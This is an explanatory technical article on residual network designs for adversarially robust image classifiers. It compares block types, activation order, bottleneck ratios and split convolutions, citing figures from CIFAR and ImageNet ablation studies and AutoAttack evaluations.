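# Robust residual network families built from architecture ablations, and how their gains held up

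## Residual networks, adversarial training and how robustness is scored

A residual network is a neural network for classifying images in which each small group of layers computes a correction to its input and adds it to that input. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label an image correctly after someone has deliberately altered it, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Networks trained in the ordinary way have very little robustness. The main remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered.

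Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups trained hundreds of residual networks with adversarial training, changing one design choice at a time. They combined the best choices into four network families: WRN-34-R, RobustResNet, RobArch and the Ra networks. Each family was more robust than standard residual networks in tests by the group that designed it. Robustness scores also depend on network size, training method and attack strength, so a gain may not come from the design alone.

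### Residual blocks and the standard networks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual block to solve a training problem. Past a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network raised even its error on the training images, although the extra layers could in principle have passed their input through unchanged. The residual block makes passing the input through the easy case. If x is the input and F a short stack of layers, the output is

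$$y = F(x) + x$$

and where no change is needed, training only has to push the weights of F towards zero. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With the added connections the order reversed, to 25.03% against 27.88%.

The layers inside F are convolutions, banks of small filters that slide over the image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of values, and the number of channels is the layer's width. A basic block has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution, and then increases the number again. Blocks that work at the same resolution form a stage. From one stage to the next, the resolution halves and the number of channels doubles.

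ResNet-50 is the usual starting point on ImageNet. It begins with a stem, made up of one convolution and a pooling step, that reduces the image's height and width by a factor of four. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 bottleneck blocks. Each block has three convolutions, so the 16 blocks contain 48 layers, and the stem convolution and final classification layer bring the total to 50. The network has about 26 million parameters.

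Robustness researchers mostly use a different design on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reduced the number of layers and multiplied the channels by a widening factor k. The networks have three stages of basic blocks, at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels. A network named WRN-d-k has depth d = 6N + 4, where N is the number of blocks per stage (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). WRN-28-10 therefore has four blocks per stage, with 160, 320 and 640 channels, and 36.5 million parameters. WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage, while WRN-70-16 has eleven and 267 million parameters.

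Wide networks suited adversarial training because it needs large models. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that withstanding strong attacks took far more capacity than classifying clean images. Later work reported robustness gains of roughly 3 to 5% from using wide networks instead of ordinary ResNets, according to *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Hanxun Huang, Yisen Wang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced WRN-34-R. The wide design kept the basic block and put normalisation and activation before each convolution, and for years few robustness researchers questioned either choice.

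### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part searches S, the set of permitted changes, for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the data. In all the work covered here, S allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most ε. This limit is usually 8/255 (eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a digital image) on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

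The inner problem has no practical exact solution, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right) \right)$$

At each step, the attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the permitted range (the operation Π). Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained with ten steps of 2/255 and tested with twenty steps of 0.8/255, an attack known as PGD-20. An attack with a single step of size ε is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Each step requires another gradient computation, so ten-step training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

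Four training methods recur in the comparisons. Standard adversarial training minimises the ordinary classification loss on PGD images alone. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the loss into a term for accuracy on clean images and a term for the gap between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image:

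$$L(f(x), y) + \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))/\lambda$$

The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Raising it from 1 to 6 on WRN-34-10 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%. Changing this one setting in the loss therefore improved robust accuracy by more than seven points without any change to the architecture.

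*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, observes that adversarial examples are defined only for images that the network classifies correctly before they are perturbed, and that the network misclassifies some training images. MART builds on this observation by adding a loss term that gives misclassified images more influence, according to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023).

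Fast-AT reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced PGD with one FGSM step from a random starting point, and added a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. They trained an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours to 43% robust accuracy at 2/255. Without the random start, their CIFAR-10 network scored 85.18% on clean images but 0.00% under PGD, because it had learned to withstand only the one-step attack. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

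Wong and colleagues described the method as equal to PGD training, but it scored lower in their own results. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% on CIFAR-10 in 69 minutes, while the best one-step version reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. The gap is wider at larger perturbation limits. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% for one-step training and 30.65% for PGD training. Fast-AT is still useful for screening many designs. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used it that way on ImageNet, then trained the chosen networks again with the standard method.

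### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers cannot compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too high.

PGD can be weak in this sense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made the attack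 work.

Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far
- the same procedure aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
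- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image

The loss in the second attack derives from the difference of logits ratio. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, with a, b and c as its three highest scores in descending order, the ratio is

$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

It reaches zero when the runner-up class draws level with the correct one. Rescaling the scores changes numerator and denominator alike and cancels out.

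Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Even a sound model's score depends on the test used. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Shihua Huang, Zhichao Lu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind RobustResNet, reports that a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES scored 55.90% under PGD-20 and 51.66% under AutoAttack. Comparing one network's PGD figure with another's AutoAttack figure can therefore create or hide a difference of about four points.

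Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They fixed limits for each dataset and ran the standard evaluation themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. They excluded networks with zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features often defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage. It also records results from attacks tailored to a particular model. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts, for example, cut one entry's score from 18.50% to 7.40%. Three of the four families had entries at or near the top of a RobustBench list when they appeared.

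### Parameters and computation

Papers state the size of a network either as its number of parameters or as the computation it needs per image, in FLOPs (here, multiply-and-add operations). The two measures can diverge widely. A 3×3 convolution with C channels in and C channels out has 9C² weights and applies all of them at every position of an H×W grid, which takes 9C²HW operations. WRN-28-10 has most of its parameters in the last stage, while its computation is spread evenly across stages. Such a convolution in the first stage, with 160 channels on a 32×32 grid, has 230,400 weights and takes 236 million operations. One in the last stage, with 640 channels on an 8×8 grid, has 3,686,400 weights but takes the same number of operations.

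A designer who moves channels from the last stage to the earlier ones can therefore hold the parameters steady while the computation climbs. WRN-34-R does this. Its widening factors are 20, 20 and 8 in the three stages, and Hanxun Huang and colleagues compared it with WRN-34-12, which has 12 in each. Since a layer's weights at equal k stand in the ratio 1:4:16 across the stages, the parameter counts are proportional to

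For WRN-34-R, 20² × 1 + 20² × 4 + 8² × 16 = 3,024, and for WRN-34-12, 12² × (1 + 4 + 16) = 3,024.

The computation is proportional to 20² + 20² + 8² = 864 for WRN-34-R and 3 × 12² = 432 for WRN-34-12, so WRN-34-R needs exactly twice as much. For the full networks, Shihua Huang and colleagues list 19.1 billion FLOPs for WRN-34-R and 9.60 billion for WRN-34-12, close to the same ratio. The parameter counts are similar, at 68.1 million and 66.5 million, so the comparison is fair on parameters but not on computation.

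### What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system, keeps the rest fixed, and records the effect. In architecture research, the word also covers swaps, such as using a different activation function. Keeping the rest fixed is hard because most changes alter the size of the network. Peng and colleagues held their ImageNet networks near 26 million parameters, so when they split convolutions into groups, which reduces the parameter count, they had to widen other layers to compensate.

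Architecture changes that each improve robustness may help less when combined. Peng and colleagues made three changes to the widths of ResNet-50 and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, where the unmodified network scored 30.43%. A milder bottleneck in the first two stages added 0.83 points, splitting the 3×3 convolutions into two groups added 1.66, and slower channel growth from stage to stage added 1.61. All three together added only 0.61 points, less than any one alone, though they would have added about 4.1 if their effects were independent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Ra networks, reported a standard deviation of only 0.15 points across repeated trainings and tests of ResNet-50 under the same scheme.

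Hanxun Huang and colleagues had the same problem on CIFAR-10 when they combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings. None of the 25 networks beat the best width change alone. Both kinds of change mostly shrink the last stage, and a network that loses too much capacity there stops learning well. Testing every combination would show which settings work best together, but the number of networks multiplies with each added choice. Shihua Huang and colleagues needed 343 networks to cover seven depths in three stages, and another 512 for eight widths. Their searches, like the others, covered only part of the possible designs.

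| Family | Authors | Date | Datasets | Networks trained | What they varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | Hanxun Huang and colleagues | October 2021 | CIFAR-10 for the search; CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for further tests | 125 depth settings, plus width tests and 25 depth–width combinations | Blocks and channels in each stage |
| RobustResNet-A1 to A4 | Shihua Huang and colleagues | December 2022 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | More than 1,200 | Block type, activation order and function, split convolutions, channel reweighting, normalisation, kernel size; depth and width of each stage |
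| RobArch-S, M, L | Peng and colleagues, *RobArch* | January 2023 | ImageNet | More than 150 | Number of stages, depth, width, stem, dense connections, kernel size, filter spacing, activation, channel reweighting, normalisation |
| Ra networks | Peng and colleagues, *Robust Principles* | August 2023 | ImageNet for the search; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for further tests | No total in the main paper | Ratio of width to depth, stem, channel reweighting, activation |

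## Activation order and bottlenecks inside the residual block

Designing a residual block involves choosing the order of its layers and the number of channels in each. Shihua Huang and colleagues tested both choices on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Peng and colleagues tested the number of channels on ImageNet but did not compare the two standard layer orders there.

### Post-activation and pre-activation

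A block contains two kinds of operation besides its convolutions. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales each channel so that its values keep a steady average and spread across a batch of images. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero. In the original block of He and colleagues, both operations follow a convolution, except that the last ReLU comes after the addition. This order is post-activation. For block number l, with W₁ and W₂ as the two convolutions of a basic block, it reads

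$$y_l = x_l + \mathrm{BN}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(W_1 x_l))), \qquad x_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_l)$$

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved both operations in front of the convolutions. This order is pre-activation:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x_l))))$$

Post-activation and pre-activation residual networks use the same convolutions but differ in how ReLU affects the skip connection, the path that carries a block's input past its convolutions to the addition. In a post-activation network, the last ReLU of each block changes everything that enters the next block, including the copy on the skip connection. In a pre-activation network, the ReLU changes only the copy that goes through the convolutions, so the network needs one extra activation after its last block, before the final classification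 layer.

Write F for everything that a pre-activation block adds to its input. From block l to a later block m, the signal is

$$x_m = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{m-1} F(x_i)$$

The input to any block is therefore an earlier input plus a sum of corrections. The gradient of the loss L has the same form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_m}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{m-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

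The 1 stands for the gradient that travels back along the skip connections unchanged, however small the weights in the blocks are. A post-activation block has an extra factor. Applying the chain rule to a single block, with F now standing for what that block adds, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{l+1}}\, M_l \left(1 + \frac{\partial F(x_l)}{\partial x_l}\right)$$

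where M_l is 1 at every position where y_l is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across many blocks these factors multiply, so the direct gradient at a position survives only if the sum was positive there in every block. Suppose that one value in x_l is 2 and the convolutions add −3. A pre-activation block passes on −1, and the gradient at that position flows back intact. A post-activation block passes on 0, and no gradient returns through that position.

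He and colleagues showed how much an open path matters by multiplying every skip connection by a constant, which shrinks the direct part of the gradient by that constant at each block. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, a factor of 0.5 reduces it to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size. The scaled network never got below 20% error on CIFAR-10, while the unmodified one reached 6.61%.

A ReLU on the path does far less damage. In a 164-layer network, training soon adjusted the weights so that the sums were mostly positive and the ReLU rarely set any to zero. It zeroed more of them in a network of about 1,000 layers, where pre-activation helped most. The table gives error rates on clean images after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians of five runs.

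| Network | Dataset | Post-activation | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| ResNet-1001 | CIFAR-10 | 7.61% | 4.92% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-200 | ImageNet | 21.8% | 20.7% |

Pre-activation also helps by normalising the input to every convolution inside a block. A post-activation block normalises the output of its convolutions but then adds it to the skip signal, so the next convolution receives an unnormalised sum. The 164-layer pre-activation network ended training with a slightly higher training loss than its post-activation counterpart but a lower test error, which He and colleagues attributed to the regularising effect of batch normalisation. Moving only the ReLU to the front of each convolution brought no clear gain, and the 110-layer network with this change had an error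 rate of 6.71%.

### Activation order under adversarial training

Shihua Huang and colleagues compared the two orders at four network sizes, from the size of WRN-28-10 to that of WRN-70-16. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), using ten-step PGD at 8/255, and repeated each experiment with different random seeds. They tested with PGD-20 and CW-40, a 40-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

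The basic block gained substantially from pre-activation. The results are plotted without exact figures, but the axis runs from 50% to 57% and the pre-activation networks score between 55.9% and 56.8% under PGD-20, so the gain is at most about seven points. The bottleneck block was much less sensitive to activation order, and pre-activation helped slightly only in large networks.

The argument about open paths does not predict such a large effect on the basic block. WRN-70-16 has 33 residual blocks, while the 110-layer network had 54 and gained only 0.24 points from the change under ordinary training. Adversarial training may make activation order matter more, but Shihua Huang and colleagues offer no mechanism and describe their conclusions as empirical.

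Switching to pre-activation also cannot improve the usual CIFAR-10 baseline, because the wide residual networks of Zagoruyko and Komodakis already use it. In the results of Shihua Huang and colleagues, the largest pre-activation network with basic blocks has 267 million parameters and scores 56.78% under PGD-20, the same as WRN-70-16, because the two have the same architecture. Huang and colleagues list pre-activation among the improvements in their final block, but their breakdown of the gains starts from a basic block that already has it. None of the roughly three points they report over wide residual networks can therefore come from activation order.

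The result matters more for networks that use post-activation, such as ResNet-50. It also matters for comparisons between a post-activation ResNet and a wide residual network, where activation order is one of several differences.

### Basic, bottleneck and inverted bottleneck blocks

A bottleneck block has an outer width, the number of channels that enter and leave it, and an inner width, the number of channels in its 3×3 convolution. The bottleneck ratio r is the inner width divided by the outer width, which is 1/4 in ResNet-50. An inverted bottleneck has a ratio above 1, so the block increases the number of channels and then reduces it.

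At equal outer width C, the blocks differ greatly in size. A basic block has two 3×3 convolutions with C channels in and out, and so 2 × 9C² = 18C² weights. A bottleneck block has

$$\underbrace{rC^2}_{1\times1} + \underbrace{9r^2C^2}_{3\times3} + \underbrace{rC^2}_{1\times1} = (2r + 9r^2)\,C^2$$

For r = 1/4 this comes to about 1.06C². With 640 channels, as in the last stage of WRN-28-10, a basic block has 7,372,800 weights and a bottleneck block has 435,200, about 17 times fewer. Replacing basic blocks with bottleneck blocks at the same outer width would therefore test a much smaller network.

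The usual remedy is to keep the inner width and enlarge the outer one. If the 3×3 convolution has m channels and the outer width is 4m, the bottleneck block has 4m² + 9m² + 4m² = 17m² weights, close to the 18m² of a basic block with m channels. In 2016, He and colleagues replaced basic blocks with bottleneck blocks in this way to turn their 110-layer network into the 164-layer one.

The parameter totals reported by Shihua Huang and colleagues fit the same construction. WRN-70-16 has eleven basic blocks per stage, with 256, 512 and 1,024 channels. Replacing each block with a bottleneck block of the same inner width and four times the outer width gives 265.0 million parameters by direct count, including the layers that adjust the skip connections between stages, and 39.0 billion FLOPs. These are close to the published figures of 265 million and 38.8 billion.

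The two versions are matched on parameters and computation, but they differ in other ways. The bottleneck version has three convolutions per block instead of two, so its blocks contain 99 layers in total instead of 66. It also passes four times as many channels from block to block, which takes more memory. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the narrow middle of the block, the added layers, and the wider path between blocks each contribute to the result.

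### The matched result on CIFAR

The table compares the two largest networks. Both use pre-activation, and the training recipe is the same.

| Test | Basic, 267M parameters | Bottleneck, 265M parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 85.51% | 85.47% | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 56.78% | 57.49% | +0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, CW-40 | 54.52% | 55.07% | +0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 56.93% | 59.24% | +2.31 |
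| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 29.76% | 32.08% | +2.32 |
| CIFAR-100, CW-40 | 27.24% | 28.61% | +1.37 |

The bottleneck block's gain on CIFAR-10 is small but larger than the variation between runs. The standard deviations under PGD-20 were 0.13 points for the basic block and 0.21 for the bottleneck. Clean accuracy stayed the same, so the attack changed fewer of the bottleneck network's correct predictions.

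The gain on CIFAR-100 is about three times as large under PGD-20, but clean accuracy rose by the same amount, so part of the improvement reflects a better classifier overall. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, a rough measure of the share of correct predictions that survive the attack, rose only from about 52% to 54%.

In tests of networks with about 36 to 267 million parameters, the basic block was more robust in the smaller networks, and the bottleneck block overtook it only as the networks grew. WRN-28-10, probably the most common network in CIFAR-10 robustness research, is at the small end of that range, where a plain bottleneck block is no improvement over the basic block.

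Shihua Huang and colleagues still chose the bottleneck block for all four RobustResNets, including RobustResNet-A1, which has only 19.2 million parameters. They chose it because it benefited from hierarchical convolutions, which split the 3×3 convolution into connected parts, and with them it beat the basic block across a wide range of sizes. The finished networks also have a milder bottleneck than the one in the matched test. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness (Supplementary Materials)* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists an inner width that is half the outer width in almost every stage, instead of a quarter.

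The inverted bottleneck did not beat the other two blocks at any size, and the group dropped it.

### The bottleneck ratio on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues varied the ratio itself in ResNet-50. They trained each network with Fast-AT and adjusted the outer widths to keep it close to 26 million parameters. Their formula defines the ratio as outer width over inner width, but their reported values are inner over outer. For example, they list a ratio of 0.25 for ResNet-50's first stage, which has 256 outer and 64 inner channels. The table uses inner over outer, and its last three columns give robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at three perturbation limits.

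| Ratio in all stages | Outer widths of the four stages | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 320, 672, 1456, 3136 | 53.47% | 41.42% | 30.11% | 13.40% |
| 0.25 (ResNet-50) | 256, 512, 1024, 2048 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 0.5 | 128, 256, 568, 1304 | 55.31% | 42.48% | 30.52% | 13.23% |
| 1 | 64, 144, 320, 720 | 53.07% | 40.93% | 29.54% | 12.70% |
| 2 | 32, 72, 168, 384 | 51.17% | 38.79% | 27.32% | 11.22% |
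| 4 | 16, 32, 88, 200 | 47.67% | 35.93% | 25.30% | 10.32% |

Bottleneck ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 differ by only 0.09 points in accuracy at 4/255. The 0.5 ratio does better at 8/255, while 0.25 does better on clean images. Accuracy falls at every perturbation limit when the ratio rises above 0.5. Compared with ResNet-50, a ratio of 4 lowers accuracy by 5.13 points at 4/255 and by more than eight points on clean images.

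WideResNet50-2 doubles the inner widths of ResNet-50 and leaves the outer widths unchanged, so its ratio is also 0.5. In the same paper, it scored 34.10% at 4/255, 3.67 points above ResNet-50, but it has 69 million parameters. The same ratio gave almost no gain at 26 million parameters, which is why it matters to compare ratios at a fixed model size.

The harm from inverted bottlenecks may come from the narrow path between blocks rather than from widening the channels inside them. At a ratio of 4, the inner widths are 64, 128, 352 and 800, no smaller than ResNet-50's 64, 128, 256 and 512. But the outer widths had to shrink to about a tenth or less of their original size to compensate for the large 3×3 convolutions.

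Tests with different ratios across stages show that the position of the inverted blocks also matters. Inverting only the last two stages, with a ratio of 2, lowered accuracy at 4/255 to 28.52%. Inverting only the first two, with a ratio of 4, gave 30.79%, slightly above ResNet-50. Only 24 and 48 channels passed between blocks in those stages, so a narrow path does not seem to hurt early in the network. The best setting combined a ratio of 0.5 in the first two stages with 0.25 in the last two and reached 31.26%. Peng and colleagues still kept 0.25 throughout the RobArch networks because it worked better with their other changes to the channel widths.

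These results apply to inverted blocks with full 3×3 convolutions. Networks such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet instead use depthwise convolutions in the middle of the block, which filter each channel separately. This reduces the weights of the 3×3 layer from 9r²C² to 9rC, so an inverted block can keep a larger outer width on the same budget. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, EfficientNetV2-S, which has inverted bottlenecks and 21 million parameters, scored 33.48% at 4/255, three points more than ResNet-50. A network with inverted bottlenecks can therefore be more robust than ResNet-50 under the same training method, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so the score does not show that inversion helps.

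### Missing tests of activation order

Nobody appears to have published a clean comparison of post-activation and pre-activation on ImageNet with adversarial training. The nearest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who removed single ReLUs from ResNet-50's blocks. Each block has three, the last of them after the addition. Robust accuracy at 4/255 changed as follows, from a starting point of 30.43%:

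- without the first ReLU, 30.34%
- without the second, 29.62%
- without the last, 27.05%

Removing the last ReLU leaves the skip connection free of activations, as pre-activation does, but it lowered accuracy by more than three points. Unlike pre-activation, it puts no ReLU before the next convolution. The last convolution of one block then feeds directly into the first convolution of the next, and the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions. Peng and colleagues also removed the last ReLU in a network with dense connections, where each block also receives the outputs of several earlier blocks. They did so because the original densely connected design used pre-activation. Accuracy fell from 30.07% to 26.15%, and they suspected that the missing activation caused the drop.

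A direct test would be easy to run, because both orders use the same convolutions, so the sizes match almost automatically, and Fast-AT would keep the training short. The ordinary training results on ImageNet suggest a small effect at ResNet-50's depth, since even the 152-layer network gained only 0.2 points. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest a small effect, since the order made little difference in bottleneck blocks, which ResNet-50 uses.

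Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. *EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a toolkit for training robust image classifiers, states that no existing work rigorously examines how structural differences between networks change robustness. That claim is too strong, given the controlled tests described above, but it is fair for activation order on ImageNet. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trained several architectures with one-step attacks, but they did so to compare training methods.

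*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust networks, argues more broadly that studies in this area often rely on adversarial training, which makes the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. This is less of a problem when both versions of a block are trained identically, as they were in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Even there, pre-activation could help by making the network harder to attack or by making adversarial training easier to optimise, and robust accuracy alone does not distinguish between these effects.

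## Split convolutions, activation functions and normalisation

In the largest CIFAR-10 networks that Shihua Huang and colleagues tested, their finished block raised robust accuracy by 3.70 points over the basic block. Switching to a bottleneck block accounted for 0.71 points, and the rest came from splitting the 3×3 convolution into smaller ones and reweighting the channels. The group kept ReLU and batch normalisation. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function and, for RobArch, removed one normalisation layer from each block.

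### Grouped convolutions

In an ordinary convolution, every output channel depends on every input channel. A grouped convolution, also called an aggregated convolution, divides the channels into equal groups and runs a separate convolution on each. With g groups, an output channel depends on only 1/g of the input channels, and the layer has 1/g as many weights.

Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, built the ResNeXt networks on this idea. They started from a sum of C small branches:

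$$y = x + \sum_{i=1}^{C} T_i(x)$$

Each branch T is a tiny bottleneck whose 3×3 convolution has only d channels. In the first stage of ResNeXt-50, the input has 256 channels, C is 32 and d is 4. The number of weights in a block is then

$$32 \times (256 \cdot 4 + 9 \cdot 4^2 + 4 \cdot 256) = 70{,}144$$

The corresponding block of ResNet-50, with 64 inner channels, has 69,632.

This sum of branches is equivalent to one bottleneck block with a grouped convolution in the middle. The first layers of the 32 branches merge into a single 1×1 convolution with 128 output channels. The 3×3 convolution treats these as 32 groups of four, and the last 1×1 convolution adds up the results. The 3×3 layer has twice as many channels as in ResNet-50 but 4,608 weights instead of 36,864, and the wider 1×1 layers add about as many weights as this saves. Under ordinary training on ImageNet, ResNeXt-50 had an error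 rate of 22.2%, against 23.9% for ResNet-50. Its training error was also lower, so Saining Xie and colleagues credited the gain to a more expressive network, not to regularisation.

When designing RobArch, Peng and colleagues tested grouped convolutions in a ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT. They kept the inner width at a quarter of the outer width and enlarged both to stay near 26 million parameters. Two groups raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 30.43% to 32.09%, and clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.31%. Beyond two groups, robust accuracy gradually declined, and varying the number of groups between stages brought no further gain.

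That decline may depend on where the saved parameters go. ResNeXt-50, which has 32 groups and 25 million parameters, uses the saved parameters for inner channels and keeps the outer widths of ResNet-50. In the same Fast-AT comparison it scored 33.08%, about one percentage point more than the network with two groups. The benefit also varies with the rest of the setup. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet with a smooth activation function, and ResNeXt-50 scored only 0.2 points higher (42.5% against 42.3%).

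### Hierarchical convolutions

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Res2Net*, also split the channels but connected the parts in a chain. After the first 1×1 convolution, their block divides the channels into s equal parts, x₁ to xₛ, where s is the scale. The first part passes through unchanged, and every other part has its own small 3×3 convolution K. From the third part on, the block adds the previous output before it applies the convolution:

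$$y_i = \begin{cases} x_i & i = 1 \\ K_i(x_i) & i = 2 \\ K_i(x_i + y_{i-1}) & 2 < i \le s \end{cases}$$

A final 1×1 convolution mixes all s outputs.

The chain gives the outputs different receptive fields. A receptive field is the area of the input that can affect one output value, and each 3×3 convolution extends it by one position on every side. RobustResNet uses s = 8. The first output has a receptive field of 1×1, the second 3×3, and the eighth 15×15, because information from x₂ can pass through seven convolutions in a row to reach the eighth output. An ordinary bottleneck block has a receptive field of only 3×3.

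The split also saves weights. A 3×3 layer with n channels has 9n² of them, while the chain has

$$(s-1) \cdot 9\left(\frac{n}{s}\right)^2$$

which for s = 8 is about 11% as many. Gao and colleagues adjusted the widths to bring their networks back to the usual size. Under ordinary training, Res2Net-50 had an ImageNet error rate of 22.01%, against 23.85% for ResNet-50. One drawback is that the convolutions in the chain have to run one after another, which can slow a network down without raising its FLOP count.

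Grouping and chaining can be combined, since each convolution in the chain can have its own groups. Shihua Huang and colleagues did this with four groups and a scale of eight. They compared different values on a small network with the depth and width of WRN-28-10.

### The gain from each part of the RobustResNet block

Each row of the table adds one part to the network in the row above. All five networks have eleven blocks per stage and 262 to 270 million parameters, and use about 39 billion FLOPs per image. Shihua Huang and colleagues trained them with the same recipe they used to compare basic and bottleneck blocks.

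| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | Change | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic block | 85.51% | 56.78% | | 56.93% | 29.76% | |
| Bottleneck block | 85.47% | 57.49% | +0.71 | 59.24% | 32.08% | +2.32 |
| + grouped convolution | 85.47% | 57.50% | +0.01 | 59.27% | 31.63% | −0.45 |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 59.48% | +1.98 | 59.32% | 33.46% | +1.83 |
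| + channel reweighting with an added skip connection | 86.55% | 60.48% | +1.00 | 60.22% | 33.88% | +0.42 |

The hierarchical convolution matters most on CIFAR-10, where it accounts for more than half of the total gain. It is the only component that adds well over a point on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the improvement was specific to robustness.

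Grouping produced no measurable gain under PGD-20, given a standard deviation between runs of about 0.3 points. Under CW-40, it gained 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues report that grouping improved robustness in bottleneck blocks across a wide range of network sizes but lowered it in basic blocks. This may be because basic blocks have no 1×1 convolution to mix the groups again.

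Each part's share of the gain might have been different if the group had added the parts in another order. For example, channel reweighting with the added skip connection brought 1.00 point in the finished block but only 0.28 points in the plain bottleneck network. The hierarchical step also changes the network's width. Splitting the convolution removes most of its weights, yet the network's total weight count stayed near 265 million, so the split network must have more channels.

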